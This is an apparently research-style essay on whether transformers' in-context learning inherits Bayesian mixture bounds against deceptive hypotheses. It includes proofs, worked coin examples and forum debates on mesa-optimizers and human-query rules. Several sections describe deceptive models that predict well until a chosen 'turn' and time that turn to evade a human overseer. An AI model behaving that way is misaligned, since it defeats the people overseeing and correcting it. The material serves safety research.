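# Does in-context learning inherit Bayesian mixture bounds against deceptive hypotheses?

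## In-context learning, mixtures and deceptive hypotheses

In-context learning occurs when a language model's predictions improve as it reads more of its input, with no change to its weights. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They usually stay fixed after training, and the model is then called "frozen". Ott (2025) writes in *Context Collapse* that the effect became widely known through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which did well at translation, question answering and arithmetic after a few worked examples in its prompt.

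A Bayesian mixture is a much older kind of predictor that also improves as it reads. It holds many hypotheses about where its data come from, takes a weighted average of their forecasts, and shifts weight towards the ones that forecast well. A theorem shows that if the true hypothesis starts with enough weight, the mixture's expected total prediction loss stays within a fixed limit of the true hypothesis's own, even when some other hypotheses predict well for a long time and then start predicting badly. This result interests people who worry about AI systems that behave well only until misbehaving benefits them. But the theorem concerns explicit mixtures, and a transformer (the neural-network design behind most current language models) is not one by construction. It learns how to use its context during training, and researchers have to find out what method it has learned.

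### A frozen model and a coin

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, ran a very simple test of in-context learning. They gave open-source models such as Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "I flipped a coin and it landed on", followed by a run of results, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to heads and tails as the next result. They rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one and treated the share for heads as the model's estimate of the coin's bias.

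With no flips in the prompt, every model favored heads, some heavily. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little for models without instruction tuning (extra training in following requests), which mostly still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent whatever bias was stated. Including actual flips in the prompt worked better. For Llama-3.1-8B, as few as three flips improved the forecast a good deal, though even a hundred did not bring it all the way to the true bias.

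Someone who starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely, and then sees k heads in n flips, should give heads a probability of exactly (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. That is 1/2 before any flips, 0.67 after three heads in four, and about 0.75 after 75 heads in a hundred. *BayesBench* (2026), a newer test that gives models one flip per turn for a hundred turns, compares their forecasts with this formula. As flips accumulated, the forecasts for differently biased coins moved apart in the right directions, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 1/2, and larger models' forecasts often moved towards 0 or 1 when the formula's value was far from both.

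Gupta and colleagues also changed the coin's chance of heads from 75 percent to 25 percent after the fiftieth flip. The standard Bayesian update, which counts every flip equally, matched the models' forecasts only in general shape. A variant that gradually discounts older flips fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. So these models update in a roughly Bayesian way, but they start from a skewed prior and give less weight to older flips. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the predictions behave this way, and expressly do not call the models themselves Bayesian. The distinction matters because predictions that look Bayesian on coin flips could come from a mechanism to which no theorem about mixtures applies.

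### Hypotheses, mixtures and log loss

In this literature, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol given the symbols so far. It can be as simple as "heads comes up 70 percent of the time" or as elaborate as a simulation of a particular person writing a particular email. The true hypothesis, written μ, is the rule that generates the data.

A Bayesian mixture, written ξ, predicts by taking a weighted average of many hypotheses' predictions. Each hypothesis has a prior weight w before any data arrive. After each symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had given to the symbol, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* applies this method to an idealised predictor that no computer could run exactly and whose mixture covers every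 hypothesis a computer program could generate.

*Higher-Order Bayesian Networks, Exactly (Extended version)* (2023) includes an example in which a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.7 or 0.4, each with a prior weight of 0.5. Two tosses both come up heads. After the first, multiplying the weights by 0.7 and 0.4 gives 0.35 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum of 0.55 gives 0.636 and 0.364. The second head updates these new weights in the same way.

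| Heads seen | Weight of the 0.7 coin | Weight of the 0.4 coin | Mixture's forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.364 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.246 | 0.626 |

Log loss is the usual way to score such forecasts. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, measured in nats. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the example, the mixture's loss is 0.60 nats for the first head and 0.53 for the second, or 1.12 in all. A predictor that used the 0.7 coin's probabilities from the start would have had a loss of 0.71. The difference, 0.41 nats, is the mixture's excess log loss on this sequence, which is due to its initial uncertainty about which coin it was.

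A deceptive hypothesis predicts as the true one does until some step, called its turn, when it deliberately starts to predict falsely. A prediction rule can do this deliberately if it is rich enough to simulate an agent, because it can then contain that agent's plans. A comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post by the AI researcher Michael Cohen, describes a hypothesis that simulates an alien civilisation whose members realise that they are in a simulation, predict well so that the updating will favour them, and eventually strike.

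Bayes' rule cannot detect such a hypothesis before the turn. Suppose the coin really does land heads 70 percent of the time, and the true hypothesis has one rival, which agrees with it for a hundred flips and from flip 101 onwards gives heads a probability of 0.1. With equal prior weights, both still stand at 0.5 after the hundredth flip, because every flip multiplied both weights by the same number. The mixture's forecast of heads then drops from 0.7 to 0.4. If heads comes up, the rival's weight falls to 0.125, and if heads comes up again, to 0.02. (A tail on flip 101 would instead raise the rival's weight to 0.75, so the recovery can take a few flips longer.)

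That calculation doesn't depend on motive, so a rule that went wrong at flip 101 by accident would lose its weight at the same rate. Motive does matter for the timing, because an agent could hold its false prediction until a wrong forecast would do unusual damage.

### Three accounts of in-context learning

Researchers disagree about what a frozen model does with its context. Ott lists two main theoretical perspectives, Bayesian inference and the emulation of gradient descent. Another view is that the model selects between learning procedures.

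On the latent-hypothesis account, the model infers which hidden source produced its context and averages over the candidates. The text so far might come from a phrasebook, a physics exam or a record of coin flips. Pretraining, the main phase of training on a very large body of text, exposed the model to many such sources, and each new token makes some of them more likely than others. This account comes closest to a direct claim that the model is a Bayesian mixture.

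The algorithm-selection account holds that the model contains several procedures for learning from data and uses the context to choose which one to run. Given pairs of numbers, for instance, it might fit a straight line when the pairs look roughly linear, and otherwise copy the answer from the most similar earlier pair.

According to the learned-optimizer account, the network's forward pass (the single run of computation that turns an input into a forecast) fits an internal model to the context, for example by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the error. In the version Ott studies, each layer of the transformer makes one such adjustment to the internal model, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Because the forward pass improves a single internal model, it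 doesn't need a list of hypotheses.

These claims are about mechanism, and different mechanisms can yield the same forecasts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a restricted setting with squared-error loss, a linear final step and fixed features. In that setting, explicitly adapting a model's parameters to the context and implicitly routing the computation according to the context both reduce to the same method, kernel ridge regression. Forecasts alone, such as the coin curves, may therefore not show which account is right.

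### Two places for a deceptive hypothesis

A deceptive hypothesis might be one of the candidate explanations of an input's source that a frozen network compares as it processes the input. The hypothesis fits the text perfectly so far but will start to predict wrongly at some later token. The data are the tokens of that single input, and the prior weights come from pretraining. If the wrong predictions start in the middle of a long input, the tokens that follow can still lower the hypothesis's weight.

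The deceptive hypothesis might instead be the trained network itself. A network assigns probabilities to next tokens, so as a whole it meets the definition of a hypothesis. Its rivals are all the other networks that training could have produced, and the data are the training set. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described two influences on which network is selected in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The loss function pushes the network's behaviour towards particular properties, and the training method's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some kinds of network over others) act on its internals. A network that predicts well throughout training and misbehaves only in use can satisfy the loss function as well as an honest one, so only the inductive biases are left to separate the two. Once training has ended and the network's parameters are frozen, no further update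 can shift mixture weight to a rival network.

Whether a network is itself a deceptive hypothesis is a separate question from whether it gives weight to deceptive hypotheses in context. A network could do perfect Bayesian averaging over its context on every training input and still be deceptive, since such averaging is a good way to achieve a low training loss. A network with no hidden plans could also give some weight to a deceptive hypothesis while processing its context.

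The two are easy to confuse, and Hubinger did so in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post presents Cohen's work with Marcus Hutter on an imitation learner, a program that acts as it predicts a human demonstrator would. The program keeps many models of the demonstrator, weights them by Bayes' rule, and asks the demonstrator for help when the plausible models disagree. Cohen claimed a bound on what a mesa-optimizer (a trained model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective) could accomplish, provided that the true model of the demonstrator has some prior weight. This claim explains the post's title, since the Alignment Forum's *Inner Alignment* page defines inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that mesa-optimizers are aligned with the objective of the training process.

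Hubinger first objected that the work had assumed the entire problem away. He took the Bayesian learner to be the trained model, and nobody can guarantee that training will produce a perfect Bayesian or any other particular kind of model. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, called this unfair, because the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesians. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that in Cohen and Hutter's setup, Bayesian updating selects among models, and the danger is that it selects a deceptive one. Hubinger agreed that he had misunderstood and marked his comment as no longer endorsed. Later in the thread he distinguished the two readings, in which the learner represents either what a trained model should do or how a training process should work.

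Hubinger still worried about how gradient descent departs from ideal Bayesian updating, because he thought most of the danger came from those departures. A mixture tracks how well each of its hypotheses is doing, whereas Hubinger sees gradient descent as a local search that ends with a single network, the easiest one to find that behaves well. Kosoy doubted that the distinction is so sharp, since she expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense of satisfying some good bound relative to a rich enough prior. Hubinger granted that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but denied that the error bounds necessarily carry over. He seems right on that narrow point, and Cohen claimed the result only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

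Cohen also suggested in passing that gradient descent might produce a network that considers diverse models of the world within a single forward pass, compares their plausibility and then acts. In such a network, some of the weighing of hypotheses happens after training, while the weights are frozen, much as the latent-hypothesis account describes.

A Bayesian mixture's expected total excess log loss is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This bound applies to in-context learning only if a frozen transformer in effect gives the true source of its input a prior weight and then updates as a mixture would. When the hypotheses are whole networks, the bound applies only if training in effect weights and updates them in the same way.

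## The mixture bound and the conditions it needs

### Dominance and the proof

The mixture bound follows from an inequality about whole sequences. Multiplying a hypothesis's forecasts along a sequence x gives the probability that the hypothesis assigns to x as a whole. Write μ(x) for the true hypothesis's probability and ξ(x) for the mixture's. The mixture's probability is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses' probabilities for x, using the prior weights. (Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that this single sum gives the same forecasts as updating the weights after every symbol.) One term of the sum is w·μ(x), and none of the others can be negative. So

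ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every sequence x.

This inequality is called dominance. In the earlier example of two coins with equal weights, the mixture gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.325, which is more than 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245.

Log losses add up along a sequence, so −ln ξ(x) is the mixture's total loss on x, and −ln μ(x) is the true hypothesis's. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the inequality gives

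total loss of ξ ≤ total loss of μ + ln(1/w).

The excess is at most ln(1/w) on every sequence, so its expected value is also at most ln(1/w), which completes the proof. In the two-coin example, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and the excess after two heads was 0.41 nats.

The bound does not depend on the sequence's length, so the expected excess per symbol tends to zero as the data accumulate. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points this out for Solomonoff's predictor.

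The bound doesn't require μ to be true, either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, states the theorem for any hypothesis in the mixture and any finite sequence, so the mixture's total loss also exceeds that of a deceptive hypothesis with weight w by at most ln(1/w). The truth of μ matters when we take expectations. If the data come from μ, no other forecast can have a lower expected loss at any step, so the mixture's expected excess loss is never negative, and there are no early expected gains to offset much larger errors later.

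### From total loss to a count of bad forecasts

Ray Solomonoff proposed the idealised predictor over all programs in 1964 and proved a version of the bound for it in 1978. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, credit him with the theorem and state it for general mixtures. If the differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true probabilities are squared and summed over every possible symbol at every step, the expected total is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. This follows from the log-loss bound because the sum of the squared differences at each step is at most the expected excess log loss at that step.

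Because the bound is on a sum of squared errors, it also limits the expected number of large errors. Any step on which the forecast for some symbol is off by more than ε adds more than ε² to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most ln(1/w)/ε². If the truth has a weight of one in a thousand, ln(1/w) is 6.9, and the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 is at most 691, even if the sequence never ends.

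On an unlucky sequence, the number of bad forecasts can exceed its expected value. Poland and Hutter show that the chance of more than ln(1/w)/(ε²δ) bad forecasts is below δ. This guarantee is weak, since at δ = 0.01 it allows a hundred times as many bad forecasts as the bound on the expected number. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) reports a sharper result for the squared Hellinger distance, a related measure of error that compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that its total exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2), or about 0.7 percent for c = 10.

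The bound does not determine when the errors happen. Poland and Hutter note that the squared differences needn't shrink steadily. For independent coin flips, the forecast will typically be off by about 1/√n after n flips. But for Solomonoff's mixture, Chernov and Hutter (2005) write in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that the class is too broad to allow useful statements about accuracy at a particular step. A deceptive hypothesis can therefore cause errors arbitrarily late without violating the bound.

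### Solomonoff's weights

Solomonoff's predictor gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A hypothesis with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million. The bound then becomes K·ln 2 nats, so each extra bit of program length adds 0.69 nats. If the true hypothesis has a 1,000-bit program, its weight is only about 2^(−1000), but the bound is still just 693 nats in total, or less than 0.0007 nats per symbol over a million symbols.

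The proof doesn't need these particular weights. Hutter derives his bounds almost entirely from dominance, which holds for any positive weights that sum to at most one. The proof also doesn't assume that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior. The bound depends only on the true hypothesis's weight, not on how the remaining weight is divided or how many deceptive hypotheses share it.

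People disagree about how much simplicity contributes to the predictor's reliability. Sterkenburg argues that dominance accounts for it, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, adds. He points out that the same family of predictors can be written in ways that have no obvious connection with short programs, and that the choice of programming language (strictly, of universal machine) remains subjective. Hutter argues that weights of 2^(−K) are the best available up to an additive constant, at least among weightings that themselves have short programs. He concedes that this is something of a bootstrap argument, since the restriction already favours simplicity. Both points seem mathematically right to me, since dominance makes the limit finite and the weights determine how large it is.

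Computability also limits how broad the class can be. Sterkenburg gives an argument, based on one by Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least ln 2 nats at every step. A transformer is a computable predictor, so it can't dominate every hypothesis that a program could express, and any bound it inherits must concern a narrower class.

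### One deceptive hypothesis with almost all the weight

Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight 2^(−20) and predicts every symbol of a binary sequence correctly and with certainty. A single deceptive hypothesis has the remaining prior weight. It makes the same predictions until it turns, and then predicts the opposite symbol with certainty.

Before the turn, both hypotheses give every observed symbol a probability of 1. So does the mixture, so its loss is zero and the weights don't change. At the turn, the mixture gives the true symbol a probability of 2^(−20) and incurs a loss of 20·ln 2 (about 13.9 nats). The deceptive hypothesis gives that symbol zero probability, so its weight drops to zero and the mixture predicts perfectly from then on.

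The total is exactly ln(1/w), so the bound can't be improved for this case. It is also the same whether the turn comes at the second symbol or the billionth. (Whether anyone can afford one forecast that is this wrong depends on what rides on it, which the bound doesn't consider.)

A less confident deceptive hypothesis spreads the same loss over several steps. For example, it might assign the true symbol a probability of 0.1 at each step after its turn.

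| Step, counting the turn as 1 | Truth's weight before the step | Mixture's forecast of the true symbol | Loss at the step (nats) | Total loss so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.29 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 2.22 | 11.42 |
| 6 | 0.087 | 0.18 | 1.72 | 13.15 |
| 7 | 0.488 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 13.76 |
| 8 | 0.905 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 13.85 |
| 9 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 13.86 |

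For several steps the forecast barely improves, even though the truth's weight is growing roughly tenfold each time. Then it recovers almost at once.

The loss could also come from many separate turns. Suppose twenty deceptive hypotheses have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 2^(−20), which leaves 2^(−20) for the truth. If they turn one at a time, heaviest first, each has exactly half of the remaining weight when it turns, so the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of 1/2 and loses ln 2 nats. After twenty turns it has again lost 13.9 nats, and the turns can be any distance apart. Hutter proves that when the truth is deterministic, a mixture that always guesses its more probable symbol makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses, which is twenty in this example. He also gives classes in which some sequence forces any deterministic guesser to make that many.

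In all these cases, the mixture recovers because it kept some weight on the true hypothesis while another was ahead. Poland and Hutter prove that a predictor that commits to the single leading hypothesis has an exponentially weaker bound.

### When the truth is missing

A mixture may not contain the true hypothesis. Suppose it instead contains a nearby hypothesis with weight w, whose expected total log loss is at most c nats more than the truth's. The mixture's log loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of the nearby hypothesis, so its expected excess over the truth is at most ln(1/w) + c. Equivalently, as Hutter puts it, we can treat the truth as if it were in the mixture with weight w·e^(−c).

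This condition is demanding because c adds up the neighbour's errors over the entire sequence. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and the closest hypothesis says 60 percent, the neighbour's expected excess is only 0.0216 nats per flip, but that adds up to 2.2 nats over a hundred flips and 216 over ten thousand. No finite c covers an endless sequence. If the neighbour instead gives the true symbol a probability of 0.01 once and is otherwise correct, c is only 4.6 nats, however long the sequence is.

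A mixture can sometimes omit the true hypothesis without harm. Suppose the true process picks one of two coins at random and then uses that coin for every toss. The mixture need not include this process as a hypothesis, because Hutter shows that including both coins is enough for dominance.

When the true hypothesis is missing from the mixture, a deceptive hypothesis can also gain weight by delaying its turn. In the 70 percent coin example, suppose the honest 60 percent hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−20) and the rest belongs to a deceptive hypothesis that forecasts exactly 70 percent until its turn. The honest hypothesis then falls behind by an average of 0.0216 nats per flip, so after a thousand flips the gap has grown from 13.9 to about 35.5 nats. The mixture can lose roughly that much after the turn before the honest hypothesis takes over.

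### Continuous classes

A mixture over every possible bias of a coin raises a different problem. If all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely, an interval of biases has positive weight, but a single value such as 0.7 has weight w = 0. This makes ln(1/w) infinite, so the simple bound is useless.

Hutter recovers a bound by using a small neighbourhood of the truth instead of the truth itself. After n flips, the bias can typically be estimated only to within about 1/√n. All the biases in an interval of roughly that width have predicted the flips about equally well, and the interval's weight is proportional to 1/√n. The logarithm of the inverse weight gives a bound of about ½·ln n, plus terms that stay roughly constant. For a class with d adjustable parameters, the leading term is (d/2)·ln n, provided the class is smooth enough.

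The limit now grows slowly with the length of the sequence. With a uniform prior and a true bias of 0.7, Hutter's formula gives about 2.2 nats for a hundred flips, 4.5 for ten thousand and 6.8 for a million. The expected excess loss per flip still goes to zero. A deceptive hypothesis that has 0.7 built in and a positive weight of its own can do slightly more damage by waiting. With half the total weight, it could increase the mixture's loss by up to about 2.9 nats if it starts predicting badly after a hundred flips, and by up to about 5.2 if it starts after ten thousand.

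The term (d/2)·ln n can be too large to give any protection when there are many parameters. With a million parameters and ten thousand symbols, it is 4.6 million nats, or 460 per symbol. This matters if the hypotheses are whole neural networks. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) derives a bound for Solomonoff's predictor in which the coefficient of ln n is the "learning coefficient", a geometric measure of a model's simplicity. This equals d/2 in well-behaved models, but it can be much smaller when many parameter settings produce the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. The result assumes independent draws from one source. It suggests that bounds based on parameter counts are too high, but it doesn't show that any trained network achieves the smaller bound.

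### Close to a mixture on average

Training lowers a network's average log loss over the pretraining distribution, without directly checking dominance. If the training sequences come from many sources, each chosen with a fixed probability, the predictor with the lowest average loss is exactly the Bayesian mixture with those probabilities as its weights. Real networks only come close to that minimum.

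In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) derive a weaker bound for a predictor whose average loss per sequence exceeds the minimum by η nats. Averaged over sources in their training proportions, the extra loss is only η. But for a particular source with weight w, the limit on the total excess rises from ln(1/w) to on the order of ln(1/w) + η/w. If w is 2^(−20) and η is 0.01, the new term is about 10,500 nats, compared with a limit of 13.9 nats for an exact mixture.

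They also show that the extra term is sometimes unavoidable, by building a bad predictor. Start with the exact mixture, and find an opening passage that one source always produces but that has a probability of only about one in a million under the mixture as a whole. After this opening, replace the next 15,000 forecasts with fifty-fifty guesses. Hardly any training sequences are affected, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 nats. Every sequence from that one source, however, runs straight into the bad stretch. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked. This construction is simple enough to verify by hand.)

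I think this is a serious problem for carrying the bound over to a trained network, because recovery after a turn may depend on such rare sequences, in which one hypothesis predicts a long stretch of the context well and then suddenly fails. If pretraining text seldom contains such reversals, a network could handle them badly with almost no increase in its average loss. A low average loss therefore doesn't rule out this failure, as dominance on every sequence would.

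### Data from the true source

The expected-loss version of the bound also assumes that the symbols come from μ. Hutter restricts his theorems to passive prediction, in which the forecasts don't affect what happens next. A language model meets this condition when it reads a finished document but not when it writes text, because each token it produces becomes part of its context.

Suppose the mixture in the single-deceiver example generates the next symbol itself by sampling from its forecast. At the turn, it will almost certainly generate the deceptive hypothesis's false symbol. Conditioning on that symbol as evidence cuts the true hypothesis's weight to zero, so the mixture never recovers. Dominance still holds on the resulting sequence, but μ(x) is zero there, so the bound reduces to ξ(x) ≥ 0 and gives no protection.

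### The conditions

For in-context learning to inherit the bound on any of the three accounts, the frozen model has to meet these conditions:

1. **Coverage.** The hypotheses that the model in effect weighs include the true source of the context, or a neighbour whose expected total loss over the whole context is only a few nats higher.
2. **Weight.** The prior weight w of that hypothesis is large enough for ln(1/w) to be a tolerable total loss. In a continuous class, the weight of a small neighbourhood takes the place of w, and the limit grows with the length of the context.
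3. **Dominance on every sequence.** The model gives each possible context at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, including contexts that are rare in pretraining.
4. **True data.** The tokens in the context come from the source that the model is supposed to predict, and not from the model's own forecasts.

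## What a bounded total loss leaves unprotected

Even if one of the three accounts justified the bound, so that a frozen model's expected excess log loss stayed below ln(1/w), only the sum of its losses would be limited. A wrong forecast about the next word of a recipe counts the same as a wrong forecast about which drug to give a patient, and either can come at any step.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with guarantees on their total shortfall assume that every mistake is recoverable. They study a learner that can make irreparable mistakes but can also ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, when the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were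 harmless, they give an algorithm that asks less and less often and whose shortfall goes to zero.

### N hypotheses and N decisions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put a version of this problem to Michael Cohen in the 2021 comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. His example has N hypotheses about what a human would do, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, k, which nobody knows in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest and implies that the correct action would be catastrophic.

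Every decision therefore looks alike to the learner, with one hypothesis against all the others. The odd one out is usually wrong, but on decision k it is the truth. A learner that must avoid every error has to keep asking the human until decision k arrives, which could be at the very end. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the truth has w = 1/N, so the learner may need about 1/w questions. (Cohen pointed out that the decisions aren't perfectly symmetrical, because bad hypotheses drop out as they err, but he accepted the conclusion.)

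With a thousand hypotheses and k = 500, an ordinary mixture loses 0.69 nats over the first 499 decisions, as a different bad hypothesis drops out each time. At decision 500 it still has 501 hypotheses and gives the right action a probability of 1/501, which adds 6.22 nats. The total is 6.91 nats, or ln 1000, which is the most the bound allows. The mixture has therefore stayed within the bound while almost certainly causing the catastrophe. A learner that asked every time would have avoided the catastrophe by asking 500 questions.

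The loss limit grows with the logarithm of 1/w, but the number of questions grows with 1/w itself. Christiano thought the weight of a correct model of a person was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make asking 1/w questions infeasible.

### Kosoy's query rule

Vanessa Kosoy replied with a rule that needs far fewer questions if malign hypotheses (those that would err on purpose to do harm) have little prior weight. The rule takes as given that the malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner discards every hypothesis whose weight is below δ. For simplicity, Kosoy assumes that each remaining hypothesis predicts either 0 or 1 with certainty.

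On each round, the learner adds up the prior weight behind each prediction, counting only the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far. If one prediction leads by more than ε, or no remaining hypothesis supports the other, the learner outputs the leading prediction. Otherwise it asks the human. As Cohen explained, a lead of more than ε is enough because the malign hypotheses can't account for all of it. A predictor made up only of harmless hypotheses would have given the same output, and Kosoy assumes that any such predictor is safe.

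While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. Once the surviving weight falls to roughly ε, an answer may eliminate only one hypothesis. But each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so no more than about ε/δ can remain. The total is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

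For ε = 2^(−10) and δ = 2^(−20), that comes to 10 + 1,024, or roughly a thousand questions, ignoring constant factors. Asking 1/δ questions would mean asking about a million. If the prior instead favours the malign side by 100 bits, then ε/δ is 2^100, or about 10^30. At a billion questions per second, this would take about 40 trillion years. The mixture bound grows much less. With ε still at 2^(−10), δ would be 2^(−110), and ln(1/δ) would rise only from about 14 to 76 nats.

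Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions when the human's choices are deterministic. If they are partly random, a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error, and he expected the number of questions to grow to about (ε/δ)², from a thousand to a million. He also worried that many AI systems might stall at the same moment while waiting for an answer. Kosoy had already called her assumption that asking is always safe questionable, and had noted elsewhere in the thread that a series of actions can be dangerous even if a harmless hypothesis proposed each one.

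### The ratio of malign to true weight

The rule is practical only if ε/δ is modest, and Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether it is. Cohen argued that at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth would have predicted something other than a given real paragraph of text. Ordinary evidence would therefore make the truth's weight grow exponentially at first, until the only serious rivals were models that could predict correctly but err on purpose. From then on, the number of questions would depend on the ratio of deceptive to true weight rather than on the truth's initial weight.

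He also guessed that the ratio favours the truth. A deceptive model has to compute the right answer and then compute whether to output it. The part that computes the right answer, taken as a model by itself, should be simpler than the whole and so have more prior weight.

Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complex than the whole. A short program can produce a long one and then run it, so an agent that reasons its way to a model of a human could have a shorter description than that model. He was less sure than Cohen about which would be shorter, but if the models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't find it surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than a deceptive one, and an overhead proportional to 2^100 is unworkable. He added that if Cohen's argument held, nobody would need a query rule, because the simplest model that fitted the data would already be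 safe. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when deceptive models would turn. Cohen noted that a single deceptive model uses up only one question, however much weight it has, because the answer eliminates it. Many more questions are needed when there are many such models and each turns at a different time. He thought that many would choose the same few important moments, since no single model gains by helping to use up the human's patience. Christiano replied that if the learner is sure to ask at moments when many models turn, a competent model would wait for a moment when fewer do. He also argued that if one deceptive model is 100 bits simpler than the truth, there are around 2^100 deceptive models that are still simpler than the truth, because anyone can pad a short program with extra bits.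 That seems right, and the extra bits could even set different times for the turn.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter later argued against the best-known reason for expecting a high ratio. That reason is Christiano's version of the simulated civilisation that predicts well in order to strike later. The beings in it can't see our world, so they have to pick which worlds to imitate by choosing at random from those that seem important and exploitable. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis draws from the same distribution of worlds and leaves the beings out. Both hypotheses still have to specify which world the data come from and where in that world.

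This is a good reply to that scenario, but nobody in the exchange calculated ε/δ. These arguments also concern priors based on program length. If a frozen transformer weighs hypotheses in context, their weights come from its training, and a 100-bit difference in either direction could have quite different causes.

### Data that the model wrote itself

All of this assumes the evidence comes from the true source. In the single-deceiver example, a mixture that updated on its own output moved away from the true hypothesis and never returned to it.

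In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call such errors delusions and show that they can occur without a deceptive hypothesis. Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model only predicts what the expert will do, it gives each box a probability of one half, sees which one the expert opens, and correctly concludes that the prize is inside.

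Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, say the first, and updates on that choice as if the expert had made it. Since the expert only opens the box with the prize, the model assigns probability one to finding the prize there. The correct probability is still one half, because the model's random choice, unlike the expert's informed one, is not evidence of where the prize is.

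The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, leaving their probabilities out of Bayes' rule and updating only on what follows. Ortega and colleagues tested both methods on a problem with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent.

When a model treats its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, against any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull earns no reward, the odds fall only by a factor of three, so even an unrewarded pull doubles them. In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show for this method, the model settled on a wrong arm for most of the twenty rounds. In all three runs with interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

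The same reasoning applies to text. What a person writes is evidence about what that person knows and intends, and a language model trained on human writing learns to treat it as such evidence. A sentence the model adds itself carries no such evidence, but ordinary next-token training doesn't teach the model to discount it. Ortega and colleagues show that the correct update generally requires an expert who can say what they would have done at each point in the model's own attempt. Recordings of past experts aren't enough if the experts acted on information missing from the recordings. The error is small when text from outside the model already makes the hidden facts clear, but it can be large when that text is ambiguous and the model can't find out more.

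Interventions wouldn't fully fix the single-deceiver example either. The true hypothesis would keep its weight of 2^(−20) instead of dropping to zero, but the deceptive hypothesis would also keep its weight, and the model would go on generating false symbols until it received outside evidence.

### Acting on a mixture

The imitator from Cohen's 2021 post avoids this problem. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the full analysis of this imitator. It updates the weights of its models only on actions that the human demonstrator chose, never on its own, so it can't develop the delusions that Ortega and colleagues describe.

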